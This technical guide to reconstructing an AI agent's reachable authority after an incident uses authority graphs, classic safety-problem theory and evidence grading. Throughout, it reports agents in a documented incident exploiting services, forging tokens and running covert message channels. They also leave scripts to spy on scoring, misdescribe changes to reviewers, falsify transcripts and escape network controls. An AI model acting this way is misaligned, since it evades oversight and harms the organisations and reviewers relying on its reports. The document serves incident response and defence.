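It seems best to count the new account and the ability to publish towards the model's effective authority and mark them as unintended, because the evaluation environment provided the connection and PyPI allowed the model to register. This is consistent with excluding strangers' leaked passwords from the environment, because the model created this account itself. The security company's credentials, by contrast, are found credentials.

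The code that ran on the scanner is harder to classify. The scanner installed and ran the package as part of its normal work, which suggests that the agent had effective authority to run code there. But the scanner was there to catch malware, and an investigator could reasonably argue that hidden code defeated that control, so the record should include both views.

Early in the run, the model noted that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet was real, but it persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. That belief may affect how we judge its behaviour, but it doesn't change who could install the package.

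### What an agent can leave behind

In ExploitGym, an agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so it couldn't watch the scoring that followed. Wijk and colleagues found that agents tried to get around this by leaving scripts that would run when another process read a particular file. The scripts were meant to send information about the scoring to the message board. Some agents set off their own scripts by accident, and many attempts failed. But after one agent had submitted its answer, its script revealed the beginning of the command that ran the scorer.

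An artifact can remain useful even when it isn't running. On 13 July, agents exploited Artifactory and stole the key it used to sign tokens. Six days later, agents based on a different internal model found signing-key material in the cache, along with the means to decrypt it and code for forging tokens. Earlier agents had left all of this where anyone using the cache could read it without logging in. The later agents used it to create a new administrator token. OpenAI points out that they didn't need a program still running inside Artifactory, because they could create new credentials.

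The key may need a different label for each group of agents. The earlier agents obtained it through exploited access, but the later ones could read it in the environment OpenAI had given them. The rule for credentials that the deploying organisation leaves within reach doesn't quite fit, because another agent left this key there. It still seems better to count the key towards the later agents' effective authority and mark it as unintended, because OpenAI controlled the cache and an inventory of what agents could read there on 19 July would be incomplete without the key.

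For each artifact, the investigator should extend the time window until the artifact expires or somebody removes it. If others may have copied the artifact, the window should also cover the copies. For example, a signing key remains dangerous after its file is deleted, for as long as any service trusts the key.

### Which safeguards stop which effects

Companies often rely on review, signatures or separate storage areas to limit what an agent can do with the objects it creates, but each of these controls covers only some of the four effects.

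| Safeguard | A consumer executes the artifact | The artifact is a new account or credential | The artifact carries messages | The artifact stays after the agent stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review before execution | Stops it if the reviewer recognises the danger before anything runs | Stops it only if new accounts also need approval | Doesn't stop it if others can read the artifact while it waits | Doesn't stop it |
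| Signed artifacts | Stops it if the consumer rejects untrusted signers and the agent can't use a trusted key | Doesn't stop it | Doesn't stop it | Doesn't stop it |
| Separate namespaces | Stops it for consumers that never read the agent's area | Doesn't stop it | Stops it between areas that are fully separate | Stops it only if the area disappears with the agent |

Review before execution might have stopped Hugging Face's build from running the beacon, but only if the reviewer had looked closely at the code. Wijk and colleagues note that the agent gave its change an innocuous and inaccurate description. Reviewers also need to avoid exposing their own systems to the code they are checking. The security company's scanner examined the malicious package by installing it, which let the code reach the company's credentials. A scanner that needs to run packages should do so on an isolated machine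 with no useful credentials.

People also can't review everything a large group of agents creates. More than 70,000 messages and files in about five days is roughly ten a minute. Automated review is more practical, and OpenAI offers a mode in which another model reviews actions that need elevated permissions before they run. In preliminary tests on records from the incident, OpenAI found that this model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested. That is encouraging, but OpenAI was testing its own product on an incident it already understood. Creating a directory also might not have counted as needing elevated permissions, in which case the model wouldn't have reviewed it.

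A signature shows which key signed an artifact and whether anyone has changed it since. Signature checks could have stopped the substituted image if the system starting containers had accepted only images signed by the trusted publisher. They would have done much less against the PyPI package. Nobody had published under that name before, so a valid signature from the model's new account would only have confirmed that the account's owner had made the package.

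The agents began signing messages on their own initiative after one accidentally impersonated another on the message board. Wijk and colleagues counted 429 signed messages and at least 19 agents that posted public keys. Signing made the unsanctioned channel more reliable. One agent also seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature, and a company's build server can fail to check signatures in the same way.

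If OpenAI had given each agent its own namespace in Artifactory, a separate area that other agents could not see or change, agents could not have used directory names as a shared message board. The separation would have had to cover every field an agent could change, because some agents also put messages in the properties of cached files. It would also have had to cover the list of packages that other agents had requested, where some agents first noticed one another.

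Giving each agent a completely separate area would make a package cache less useful, because each agent might have to download the same package. A company could instead keep each agent's own files in a private area and let all agents read a shared collection that only a trusted service can add to. But if agents can choose what the service adds, or see what others have requested, they may still be able to exchange messages through it.

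Separating one service also doesn't separate the others. Agents passed files through Hugging Face datasets and an outside storage service as well as Artifactory. OpenAI eventually removed Artifactory from these research environments, and it says it is isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that high-risk workloads can still reach.

None of these safeguards reliably deals with new accounts or with objects that outlast the agent. A company can require approval before an agent creates an account, and prevent the agent from giving that account more permissions than the agent has. It can also set expiry dates and delete the agent's files, scripts and accounts when the task ends. The expiry dates have to apply to everything the agent creates, because a one-hour limit on the agent's token is little protection if the agent can use that hour to create an account that never expires.

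## Combine the grants into one graph and compute the reach

By this stage the investigator has separate lists of the agent's accounts, the identities its brokers would issue, the reach of its vendor tokens and the objects it could create. An entry on one list may matter only because of an entry on another. For example, permission to edit a code repository can give the agent access to passwords if the build server runs files from that repository under an account that can read those passwords.

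The investigator can find such connections by combining the lists into an authority graph, which maps principals, credentials and resources and links each one to whatever it gives access to. A short program can then follow the links from the agent's own accounts and list everything the agent can reach.

### What each link records

Each link connects what the agent needs to what it gains, and many links need several things at once. To release software, for example, an agent might need both write access to the code and a signing key. Wu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Who Can Make the Action Happen?*, point out that an ordinary graph can't show that both are required. If one arrow runs from write access to "release" and another runs from the key to "release", a program that follows arrows will report that either is enough. Letting a single link start from several points solves this and turns the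 graph into a hypergraph. The paper is a security company's preprint and hasn't been peer reviewed, but this point is much older and comes from research on attack graphs and fault trees.

For each link, the investigator also records any conditions, the dates when it was open, the evidence for it, and a label. The label is "given" for effective authority, "found" for found credentials, and "exploited" for exploited access.

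The graph should mark links that pass on information separately from links that pass on access. When the invoice agent asks the reporting bot about Payroll, it learns what the folder contains but gains no permission to open it. Bishop's *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model* uses separate rules for the two because many security policies exist to stop the release of information, whether or not access rights change. An agent that reads a token can use it to gain access, so the investigator should also link every place the agent could read to whatever the tokens stored there would open.

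### Repeat until nothing new appears

The calculation works like the passes through the brokers' rules, but it follows every kind of link:

```
reached = the agent's accounts and credentials,
          plus everything their own permissions cover

repeat
    new = nothing
    for each link in the graph
        if reached contains everything the link needs
        and the agent could have met the link's conditions
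        and the link was open during the time window
            add to new whatever the link gives
            that is not already in reached
    add new to reached
until new is nothing
```

Computer scientists call the final result a fixed point, because applying the links again doesn't change it. Every round except the last adds at least one item, so with 500 items in the graph, the program must stop within 501 rounds.

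The investigator runs the program three times. The first run uses only the "given" links and produces the agent's effective authority. The second adds the "found" links and shows what other people's credentials made available. The third adds the "exploited" links and shows what the agent could reach by defeating controls. The order matters because an item's label depends on the whole route to it. For example, the first run would not reach the storage driver's tokens at Hugging Face, because the agents had to exploit a flaw before they could request them.

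If the investigator checks only that each link was open at some point in the time window, the graph can join links that the agent could never have used together. Suppose the build account lost its access to the company's passwords at 11:00, and the agent gained permission to edit the repository at 14:00. Both links were open that day, but the agent could never have used the repository to reach the passwords. The investigator can instead record the earliest time the agent could have reached each item, then use a link from that item only if it had not closed by then. If an item expires, as tokens do, the investigator also has to check that the agent could still have held it.

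### From 43 resources to 442

A software company uses an agent to fix bugs. The company's access review lists 43 resources for the agent's account: 40 repositories, 2 of which the agent can change, and 3 projects in an online tracker where staff record bugs. The review is accurate. The investigator then adds these links:

| Link | What the agent needs | What it gains | Condition | Open | Evidence | Label |
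|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity broker | Its own account | 300 build logs and the staging system | The request comes from the company's network | Since January | The broker's rules | Given |
| Tenant token | The settings file of its tracker tool | 22 more projects, making 25 | None | Since March | The vendor's record of scopes | Given, unintended |
| New workflow | Write permission on either of the 2 repositories | 60 secrets, such as passwords and keys | None | Since January | The build server's settings | Given, unintended |
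| New package version | A publishing key, which is one of the 60 secrets | The ability to run code on 15 services | The services install new versions automatically | Since May | The services' settings | Given, unintended |
| Billing service | The ability to run code on that service, one of the 15 | The customer database | None | Since last year | The database's permissions | Given, unintended |

A workflow is a file of instructions that the build server runs automatically. It runs under a build account that can read the secrets. The agent can read the tracker tool's settings file, so it has the tenant token from the start.

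The investigator counts repositories, projects, logs, systems, secrets, services and databases. The workflow and the package don't count, because the agent would have made them itself. The program then produces these totals:

| Round | What the agent newly reaches | Added | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40 repositories and 3 projects | 43 | 43 |
| 1 | 300 build logs, the staging system, 22 projects and 60 secrets | 383 | 426 |
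| 2 | 15 services | 15 | 441 |
| 3 | The customer database | 1 | 442 |
| 4 | Nothing | 0 | 442 |

The agent could reach about ten times as many resources as the access review listed. Nearly all the extra ones appear in the first round, but the database, which would worry the company most, appears last. To reach it, the agent would create a workflow, use it to read the publishing key, publish a new version of the package, and wait for the billing service to install it. No single link in this route includes both the agent and the database, so somebody reading the lists separately would probably miss it.

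### Remove one link at a time

The investigator can find out how much each link matters by removing it and running the program again:

| Change | Resources still in reach | Resources lost | Customer database |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 442 | 0 | In reach |
| Remove the broker | 141 | 301 | In reach |
| Remove the tenant token | 420 | 22 | In reach |
| Require a person's approval before a workflow runs | 366 | 76 | Out of reach |
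| Remove the billing service's access to the database | 441 | 1 | Out of reach |

Removing the broker cuts the number of resources the agent can reach by 68% but leaves the database exposed. Removing the billing service's access to the database puts only the database out of reach, although the billing service presumably needs that access to do its job. A manager who judged these changes by the number of resources removed would choose to remove the broker first.

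The count is still useful for estimating work, such as how long it will take to search 300 build logs for leaked passwords. But it can't replace a list of the worst outcomes, which people who know the business should write before they see the results. This company's list might include reading customer data, changing the software its customers run, and deleting its code. For each outcome, the investigator records every route the program finds and the weakest evidence along each one. If the only evidence that services install new versions automatically is an engineer's recollection, the evidence for the whole route to the database is no stronger than that recollection.

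Removing links one at a time can mislead when there is more than one route. Suppose the staging system also holds a copy of the database password. Requiring approval for workflows would then leave the route through staging open, and removing the broker would leave the route through the workflow open. Neither change would protect the database by itself, but together they would block both routes. Wu and colleagues address this by looking for minimal sufficient sets, which are combinations that make an outcome possible but stop doing so if any member is missing. They apply the idea to the parties that control a system, but it works for permissions too. In the original example, write permission on either repository is enough, so each permission is a minimal sufficient set by itself, and removing only one would not prevent the outcome.

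The figure of 366 also assumes that the approval is independent of the agent. Wu and colleagues argue that a second component adds no real separation if the party it is meant to check can change its rule, produce everything it accepts, switch it off or bypass it. An agent that could edit the list of approvers could still reach all 442 resources. Wu and colleagues analysed a protocol from their own company and found that the ordinary route to a protected action needed five separately controlled parties, but a route that involved replacing a certificate needed only three. Permissions for updates, maintenance and recovery therefore belong in the graph alongside those for everyday work.

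### Why no method works for every system

The program stops because the graph contains a fixed number of items. If the agent can create things, that number may not be fixed. The agent could create an account, use it to create a repository, and add a workflow to the repository that creates another account. Computer scientists showed in the 1970s that when new items can be created without limit, no program can compute the reach in every case.

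*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) represents a computer system as a table called an access matrix, with a row for each subject, such as a running program, and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object. Commands change the table. A command checks that certain rights are present, then carries out a fixed list of steps, which may add or delete rights or create or destroy subjects and objects. One example command lets the owner of a file give somebody else the right to read it.

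"Protection in Operating Systems" defines the safety problem as determining whether any sequence of commands could put a particular right somewhere it had not been before. The paper proves that no algorithm can solve this problem for every system, although it can be solved for some.

The proof uses the access matrix to simulate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape, one cell at a time. Harrison and colleagues represent each cell by a subject. Each subject owns the next, which keeps the cells in order, and a right that the subject has over itself records the cell's symbol. Another right marks the machine's current position and state. A command carries out one step of the machine's program by checking and changing these rights. When the machine needs more tape, a command creates a new subject. One right appears only if the machine reaches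 its final state, and mathematicians already knew that no algorithm can predict for every machine whether that will happen.

The proof depends on creation to supply the unlimited tape. If no command can create anything, the table has a fixed size and a program can in principle check every version of it, though there may be far too many to check in practice. With 5 subjects, 10 objects and 3 kinds of right, the table has 150 entries, each present or absent, so there are 2^150 (about 10^45) possible tables. Harrison and colleagues proved that the problem without creation is PSPACE-complete. This means it is among the hardest problems that can be solved with memory that grows only moderately with the size of the problem, and it probably takes exponential time in the worst case.

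The problem becomes much easier if rights can't disappear either. The 150 entries can then change only from absent to present, so there can be at most 150 changes. The program above relies on both simplifications, because it works from a fixed list of items and never removes anything from the reached set.

Harrison and Ruzzo later showed, as Bishop recounts, that the safety problem remains unsolvable in general even if nothing is ever deleted and each command checks at most two conditions. It becomes solvable if each command checks only one, but an investigator can't usually rely on that exception because links that require two conditions are common.

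In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li found two errors in the 1976 paper, though its main result stands. One is that the paper's definition counts a right as newly acquired if it was absent immediately before a command added it, even if it had been present earlier and then deleted. Tripunitara and Li think Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman most likely meant a right that was absent at the start. An investigator should use that meaning too, because an agent that regains a permission it began with hasn't extended its reach.

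Harrison and colleagues write that their result "should not dampen the spirits" of people verifying operating systems, who have to work on restricted or individual cases. An investigator has an individual case, with one environment and one time window. The paper also suggests removing the reliable subjects, who could grant the right but won't, before running a safety test. An administrator could have given the agent access to anything, so a graph that included the administrator's voluntary help would show the agent reaching everything.

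### The take-grant model

Also in 1976, Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976), in *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security*, warned that simple protection rules can interact in extremely complex ways. Their work led to the take-grant model, for which a computer can solve a version of the safety problem quickly. The model represents a system as a graph and has four rules:

- Take: if the agent has the "take" right over an account, it can acquire any right that account has.
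- Grant: if the agent has the "grant" right over an account, it can give that account any right the agent has.
- Create: the agent can create a new subject or object and have any rights over it.
- Remove: the agent can give up rights it has.

Permission to request tokens for another account is much like a take right, and permission to add users to a group that the agent controls is similar to a grant right.

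*Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model* (Snyder, 1980) describes a test called can-share, which determines whether a subject could acquire a given right if every subject in the graph cooperated. When the graph contains only subjects, the subject can acquire the right if another subject already has it and a path of take and grant links connects them, regardless of the links' direction.

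Suppose the agent has a grant right over a build program, and the build program has a grant right over a server. The agent can give rights to the build program but can't take any from it.

1. The agent creates a folder and has both take and grant rights over it.
2. It gives the build program the grant right over the folder.
3. The build program puts its own right over the server into the folder.
4. The agent takes that right from the folder.

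The agent has reversed the direction of the link by creating one folder. The third step works only if the build program would share its right. As with Alice and Bob, knowing how the program behaves may therefore rule out the route.

Snyder also defines can-steal, which is true when a subject could acquire a right without any original owner granting it. His conspiracy measure is the smallest number of subjects that have to act. An investigator could use that number to decide which routes to check first, since a route that needs one program to misbehave seems more plausible than one that needs six.

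The tests for sharing and stealing take time proportional to the size of the graph. This holds even though subjects can create any number of new nodes, because the answer depends only on the paths in the original graph.

This speed comes from very simple rules. A take right lets its holder take everything, with no way to require a ticket number, limit the token to one service or demand a second person's approval. Most identity brokers have conditions like these, so the basic model would show an agent reaching far more than it could. *Practical Take-Grant Systems*, a doctoral thesis on whether the model applies to real computers, concludes that it can help find security flaws in existing systems with suitable extensions to the model.

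### Model the kinds of object an agent could create

An investigator needs a model between these two, with detailed conditions on each link and a calculation that always finishes. One restricted model achieves this by limiting creation. As Bishop describes it, an object can never have more rights than its creator, and different types of object can't create each other in a circle. These limits make the safety problem solvable, but real environments often break the second one because an account can create a workflow that creates another account.

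A practical remedy is to use one point in the graph for each kind of object the agent could create. A single point called "new workflow" stands for every workflow the agent might write. This removes the unlimited supply of separate subjects that the Turing machine needed for its tape. The graph has a fixed number of points again, so the program stops.

The result is still a reliable upper limit, because a point that combines two objects has all the rights of both. Each link requires only that the agent has certain things, so any link that worked for either object still works for the combined one. Harrison and colleagues also merge a newly created object with an existing one in a proof about simpler systems. If the program can't reach the customer database with these combined points, the agent couldn't have reached it through any number of separate objects, provided the graph includes every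 relevant link.

Some links work only when something is absent. For example, a build server may run a workflow automatically unless the repository has a protection rule. If the agent can delete that rule, the investigator should add the deletion as a link that leads to an unprotected repository. Otherwise the program will treat the rule as permanent and understate the agent's reach.

Combining objects into one point can also make the count too high, because the point can have a set of properties that no single object could have. Suppose workflows in one of the company's writable repositories can read the secrets but need approval, while workflows in the other start automatically but can't read any secrets. A single "new workflow" point would represent a workflow that starts automatically and reads all 60 secrets. The program would report 442 resources instead of the correct 366, and would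 wrongly include the database. Using a separate point for each repository fixes this. A good rule is to give two objects the same point only if the same consumer uses them, under the same identity and after the same check.

The graph also leaves out limits on numbers, because one point stands for any number of accounts. If a payment needs approval from two different accounts and the agent can create accounts, the investigator therefore has to treat the condition as met. This overstates the agent's reach if the service lets it create only one account. The investigator can add the limit as a condition once the vendor has confirmed it.

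### Existing tools for tracing access paths

Investigators can use existing tools to build part of the graph. Besides Quarkslab's tool for Entra ID, they can use BloodHound, an open-source tool that maps routes to powerful accounts in Microsoft's identity systems, and Principal Mapper, which does similar work for AWS. *SoK* (2025), a review of agent security, describes graph methods that measure an action's possible impact by the set of resources its subject can access, which is the same idea as the reached set.

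The main limitation is coverage. A tool that reads the company's identity settings might find the broker, and with it 301 of the 399 resources missing from the access review. But it would not detect that the build server runs new workflows or that 15 services install a certain package, so it could still miss the entire route to the database. The investigator has to add these links between systems from the earlier steps of the reconstruction.

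A general rule language such as Datalog can help combine the grants. A Datalog program applies rules to known facts until no new facts appear, so the authority graph is easy to write as one. Zhou and Zhang describe work by Palumbo and colleagues that checks Datalog policies against graphs of recorded events. Zhou and Zhang note that such history-based checks can enforce a rule about several calls only when the monitor observes those calls.

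Tools that measure excess access may underestimate it if they count only explicit grants. *CreepScope* (2026) defines an agent's excess as the authority it could reach minus the smallest set of permissions its work requires. It distinguishes reachable authority from explicitly granted authority, but the two are equal in its simulator, which has no credentials or delegation paths. They differ for the bug-fixing agent. If its task needed one repository and one tracker project, its excess would be 41 resources according to the access review and 440 according to the graph.

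Finding a route doesn't show that the agent used it. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes a graph analysis for groups of agents with different permissions. It states that a positive result identifies a configuration for people to review, but doesn't establish malicious intent or that the sequence of actions took place.

### Combinations of permitted operations

An agent can also combine its permissions to do something company policy forbids, such as reading salary data and then sending it to somebody outside the company. *ChainCaps* (2026) calls this permission laundering.

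Listing every such combination is impractical. If the bug-fixing agent can write to its 2 repositories and all 25 tracker projects, it could copy information from any of the other 441 resources to any of those 27 places, which makes 11,907 combinations. It is more useful to start from the list of worst outcomes and ask, for example, whether the agent could both read customer data and write somewhere outsiders can see.

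Some companies may have controls that allow two operations separately but block the combination. The program above doesn't account for these, because it assumes that using one permission never takes away another. *ChainCaps* describes a control that attaches limits to the data itself. Those limits can tighten as the data passes from one tool to the next, but never loosen. With such a control, the agent could still reach both the salary file and the email system, but it shouldn't be able to email the salaries.

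*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) instead uses a list of forbidden combinations of actions. A gateway outside the model records what the agent has done during a session and blocks any action that would complete a combination on the list. If the agent has read a confidential document, for instance, the gateway can block it from sending external email. In a test with 544 attempts to steal data, the gateway blocked every attempt when it used the full list. When Muruaga removed one pair of actions from the list, 39.9% of the attempts succeeded. In a separate test, the control reduced the share of legitimate tasks the agent completed by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person could approve high-impact actions, and by 13.9 points when nobody could.

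An investigator should check for two weaknesses before using such a list to rule out an outcome. An agent may be able to avoid a forbidden pair by adding a step, such as copying the document to an internal file and sending that instead. Muruaga's system can block longer sequences like this only if somebody has listed them. It also starts a new record for each session, so an agent can get past the control by reading the document in one session and sending it in another. If the agent could start new sessions or pass notes to other agents, the investigator should leave the combination in the results.

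Some violations can't be reliably detected by any check of a single session. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who lets a scheduling assistant share when they are free but not why they are busy. The assistant can read the whole calendar. Suppose it offers different free times depending on whether a busy slot is a confidential interview or an ordinary meeting. All the times it offers are free, so each message looks acceptable, but the choice of times reveals something about the interview.

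Detecting this requires comparing two runs with the same free times but different reasons for being busy. Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm will miss every violation of this kind, however good the model behind it is. If the agent's choices are partly random, comparing runs gives only statistical evidence. An authority graph can show that the assistant was able to read the reasons and send the proposals, but not whether the reasons influenced what it sent.

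## Check the result against logs, tests and conflicting accounts

The authority graph shows what the agent could have reached if every link worked as the investigator recorded it. But some links are based on settings that don't behave as written, and others on an engineer's memory. The investigator therefore grades the evidence for each link and looks for records that confirm it or rule it out.

### Grade each link

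Three grades are enough for most investigations:

- Shown in configuration: the settings at the time allowed the access, but nobody has tried it.
- Confirmed by a test: somebody repeated the step on a copy of the system, and it worked.
- Exercised: records from the incident show that the agent used the link.

A link that rests only on somebody's recollection stays "possible" until better evidence turns up.

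Suppose the company with the bug-fixing agent grades the five links that took the agent from 43 resources to 442:

| Link | Best evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Identity broker | The build server's log shows the agent opening 12 of the 300 build logs | Exercised for 12 logs, shown in configuration for the rest |
| Tenant token | The vendor's record of scopes | Shown in configuration |
| New workflow | On a copy of the build server, a workflow read all 60 dummy secrets | Confirmed by a test |
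| New package version | On copies of the 15 services, 14 installed the package | Confirmed by a test for 14, ruled out for the billing service |
| Billing service's access to the database | The database's permissions | Shown in configuration |

The billing service's settings allow automatic updates, but the test showed that another file locks the service to one version of the package. The agent could not have run code there by publishing a new version, so the billing service and the customer database both come off the list, leaving 440 resources. This is correct only if the file already existed on the day of the incident. If an engineer added it during the clean-up, both resources belong on the list.

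The 12 build logs are part of the agent's exercised authority, the part that the evidence shows it used. The agent may have used more than these 12, so the other 288 stay on the list.

The investigator needs both a grade for how good the evidence is and a label for the kind of access ("given", "found" or "exploited"), because an agent can use access that nobody gave it.

A safe test uses dummy secrets, a test account with the agent's permissions, and a copy of the system that has no connection to live systems. An investigator who finds a credential should never try it on somebody else's service, since that would be another unauthorised use. The service's owner can look up what it opens. The developer can usually help most with a suspected software flaw. OpenAI reported the Artifactory flaws to JFrog, which makes the software, and the two companies reproduced them and checked the patches.

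### Choose the records and save them in time

No single log covers an agent's whole route, so the investigator has to combine several. Some logs are deleted much sooner than others. The retention periods below are typical, but actual periods depend on each service's settings and the customer's subscription.

| Question | Record | What it often omits | When it may disappear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which identities did the agent obtain? | The broker's log of issued tokens | Forged tokens, and how anyone used a token afterwards | After weeks or months |
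| What did an account do at a cloud provider or vendor? | The provider's audit log | Which agent instance used the account, and sometimes which files it read | After weeks or months |
| What did a workflow run? | The build log | Secrets that the server hides, and network traffic from the code | After weeks or months, or when somebody deletes the run |
| Where did the agent send requests? | The network log | The contents of encrypted traffic, and the final destination behind a relay | After days or weeks |
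| What did the agent try, and why? | The agent's transcript | Work by programs it left running, and activity lost in a reset | At the next reset, if nobody stores it elsewhere |

Investigators should usually collect evidence from the agent's own machine first, because its files may vanish when the run ends. Responders can also destroy evidence when they repair systems. When OpenAI took its compromised Artifactory service offline on 5 July, it kept the old storage before switching to a new instance, which had none of the agents' earlier messages.

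Saving a record late can also weaken it. OpenAI copied the July message board on 20 July, but by 19 July, agents had administrator access to the cluster that ran Artifactory. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents materially altered the messages, but could not rule it out.

Transcripts are the best source for an agent's reasoning, but the agent may be able to interfere with them. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. These findings could both be true if the copies or the attempts were different, but the reports don't make clear whether they were. Investigators therefore need records outside the agent's control, such as logs kept by the receiving service or stored in an account where none of the agent's credentials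 can change them.

Records from the receiving service also have gaps. In July, one OpenAI workload sent requests to Hugging Face through an outside service that takes screenshots of web pages. Hugging Face's logs would presumably show the screenshot service as the caller, so an investigator would also need a record from OpenAI's side to connect the requests to the agent.

The two companies made such a connection on 20 July. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the files it had saved from an outside storage account, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. This showed only that the companies might be investigating the same incident, since several attackers can find the same leaked credential. But Hugging Face had also found the same storage account and the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory service, which is much harder to explain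 as a coincidence.

### Use refused requests as evidence of limits

A refused request can show where a credential's access ended. OpenAI describes a GPT-5.6 agent that ran code on a Hugging Face worker and obtained temporary credentials for the node, the machine running the worker. These let the agent read information about that node and its own pod. When the agent tried to list more of the cluster or read the cluster's stored secrets, the system denied the requests.

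The refusals the GPT-5.6 agent received are better evidence than a settings file, because the real system applied its rules to the agent's own credential. The investigator can remove the direct link from that node credential to the cluster's secrets, but the secrets have to stay in the graph. On the same weekend, agents running the internal research model used a different credential, a worker's service-account token, to read a secret containing the connector credential that opened many other clusters. An investigator who assumed the whole group faced the same limits as the GPT-5.6 agent would have missed most of what happened.

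A refusal may also apply to only one route. On 9 July, OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked an agent's attempt to reach the internet, but the agent then reached it through Artifactory. After OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory, three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed on 6 July, but an agent reached a public bug-tracking site about 35 hours later. Someone testing the rebuilt service on the afternoon of 6 July might reasonably have concluded that the repair had worked.

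A service may refuse a request because the account lacks permission, the request is badly formed or the service is down. Only the first reason shows a limit on the account's permissions. After Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, one agent received an error that commonly means a service is unavailable. It reasoned that the service was probably overloaded and decided to wait. Refusals that occur after a company revokes access don't show what the credential could do before then.

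For each refusal, the investigator should record the credential, the exact request, the time and the error. It also helps to check whether the service logs refused requests. If it logs only successes, a log with no refusals doesn't show that all the agent's requests succeeded.

### Compare the accounts of the cluster access

OpenAI and Hugging Face describe the agents' access to Hugging Face's clusters differently:

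| | Hugging Face's account | OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The connector step came at 22:43 UTC on 11 July | An agent read the connector secret shortly before midnight and used it around midnight |
| Access | Full administrator rights | "administrator-equivalent, read-only inventory access to the cluster" |
| Clusters | Two within one second, then most of the others with the same binding | About 54 destinations listed, administrator-equivalent access to one cluster, and pods created in two connected clusters early on 12 July |

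The time in the first column comes from noze, which cites Hugging Face's timeline. Hugging Face and OpenAI are probably describing the same step, because both accounts involve the same credential, on the same evening, and a list of the clusters it could open. But OpenAI gives only approximate times, and its table of events has no entry for the step, so nobody can match the accounts to the minute.

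"Administrator-equivalent" most likely describes what the credential allowed, while "read-only" describes what the agent did with it at first. An agent would fit both descriptions if it had full administrator rights, including the right to make changes, but at first only listed what was there. OpenAI doesn't confirm this, so an investigator should mark it as an interpretation.

The later pods show that agents could change things in two clusters, but they may not show what agents did with the connector credential. OpenAI attributes the second pod to access associated with a compromised worker and doesn't name the credential used for the first.

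OpenAI's wording also varies. Its summary describes administrator-equivalent access to one cluster and a privileged pod in another, while a later passage describes "administrative and host-level access across multiple Hugging Face clusters", which is closer to Hugging Face's account. Hugging Face has the clusters' settings and logs, so it is better placed to know how many of them accepted the credential.

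Similar durations in the accounts may cover different periods. OpenAI writes that the agents went from running code in one worker to this wider access in under 13 hours. Delinea's and noze's times for the move from the worker to the connector give about 12 and a half hours. But OpenAI puts the first command on a worker at 16:07 UTC on 11 July, so its 13 hours could run until about 05:00 the next morning. Delinea's sequence starts at 10:10, when the agents read the worker's Kubernetes token.

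The 10:10 reading also needs explaining, because it is almost six hours before the first command in OpenAI's account. Wijk and colleagues also date the first code execution to around 16:00. Agents may have obtained the token through the earlier flaw, which they had been using since 04:38 and which returned files from a worker without running any commands. If so, they had the token before they started running code in the afternoon.

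The investigator should write down a disagreement like this instead of choosing one version and deleting the other. For the connector, the entry might read:

- Permission: administrator on every cluster with the shared binding, shown in Hugging Face's configuration.
- Exercised: administrator access on at least two clusters according to Hugging Face, and a list of about 54 destinations according to OpenAI.
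- Unresolved: how many clusters the agents entered, and exactly when.
- What would settle it: the connector's request log and each cluster's audit log for the night of 11 July.

The 54 destinations the broker advertised don't belong in the count of clusters entered. An agent can list a destination without connecting to it, and some of the 54 may have refused the credential.

### Separate write access from changes and releases

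After an intrusion, people often ask whether the attacker "had write access to the code". Having access doesn't establish whether the attacker changed anything or whether any change reached other people. These questions need separate entries because they depend on different evidence.

The credential's scopes and the service's rules show whether the agent could write. The investigator can find out whether it did by checking the log of changes and comparing the current files with a copy from before the incident. Release, deployment and download records show whether users or live systems received a change.

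In the case of the draft pull request at Hugging Face, agents had write access and used it to change a private repository, but the change went no further than an automated build. An entry that read only "write access to source code" would make the incident sound worse than it was, while "no malicious release" would leave out both the change and the build.

In its first disclosure, Hugging Face said it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications that users host there). It also said it had verified that its container images and published packages were clean. The second statement is stronger, because a company can fail to find evidence without having checked every file. But Hugging Face didn't explain how it verified them, so an outsider can't judge how thorough the check was.

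Hugging Face's statement that there was no tampering with public datasets is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's report that a workload repurposed a public Hugging Face dataset repository to store private data it had taken. Hugging Face may have meant that agents didn't alter material other users relied on, or the agents may have controlled the repository. The investigator's record should name the repository, the change and anyone who could have downloaded its contents, because "no tampering" is too vague.

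Agents can publish data as well as software. Some workloads read secrets from Hugging Face's production clusters and put them in public locations, and other workloads later downloaded and decrypted them. The investigator would record that the agents could read the secrets, that they published copies, and that at least some copies reached another system.

### How Hugging Face reconstructed the attack

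Hugging Face could not see inside OpenAI's environment, so it relied on what the agents left elsewhere. According to its summary, quoted by Schneier on Security, the agents had used a sandbox at another company as their base, and Hugging Face retrieved some of their logs from it while stopping the intrusion. It matched the logged actions to commands and evaluation submissions, then compared them with records from its own dataset workers and other systems.

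The agents had encrypted many of the instructions and files they sent, and Hugging Face used AI models to decipher most of them. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the attack material, so it switched to GLM-5.2, an openly available model it could run on its own machines. Running the model there also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

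The result was about 17,600 actions, grouped into about 6,280 clusters of related activity. The actions run from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July. The first was about six hours before OpenAI's earliest record of agents running code on the outside sandbox. Hugging Face also counted evaluation submissions, so the earliest actions may have been submissions that agents made before they could run commands in the sandbox.

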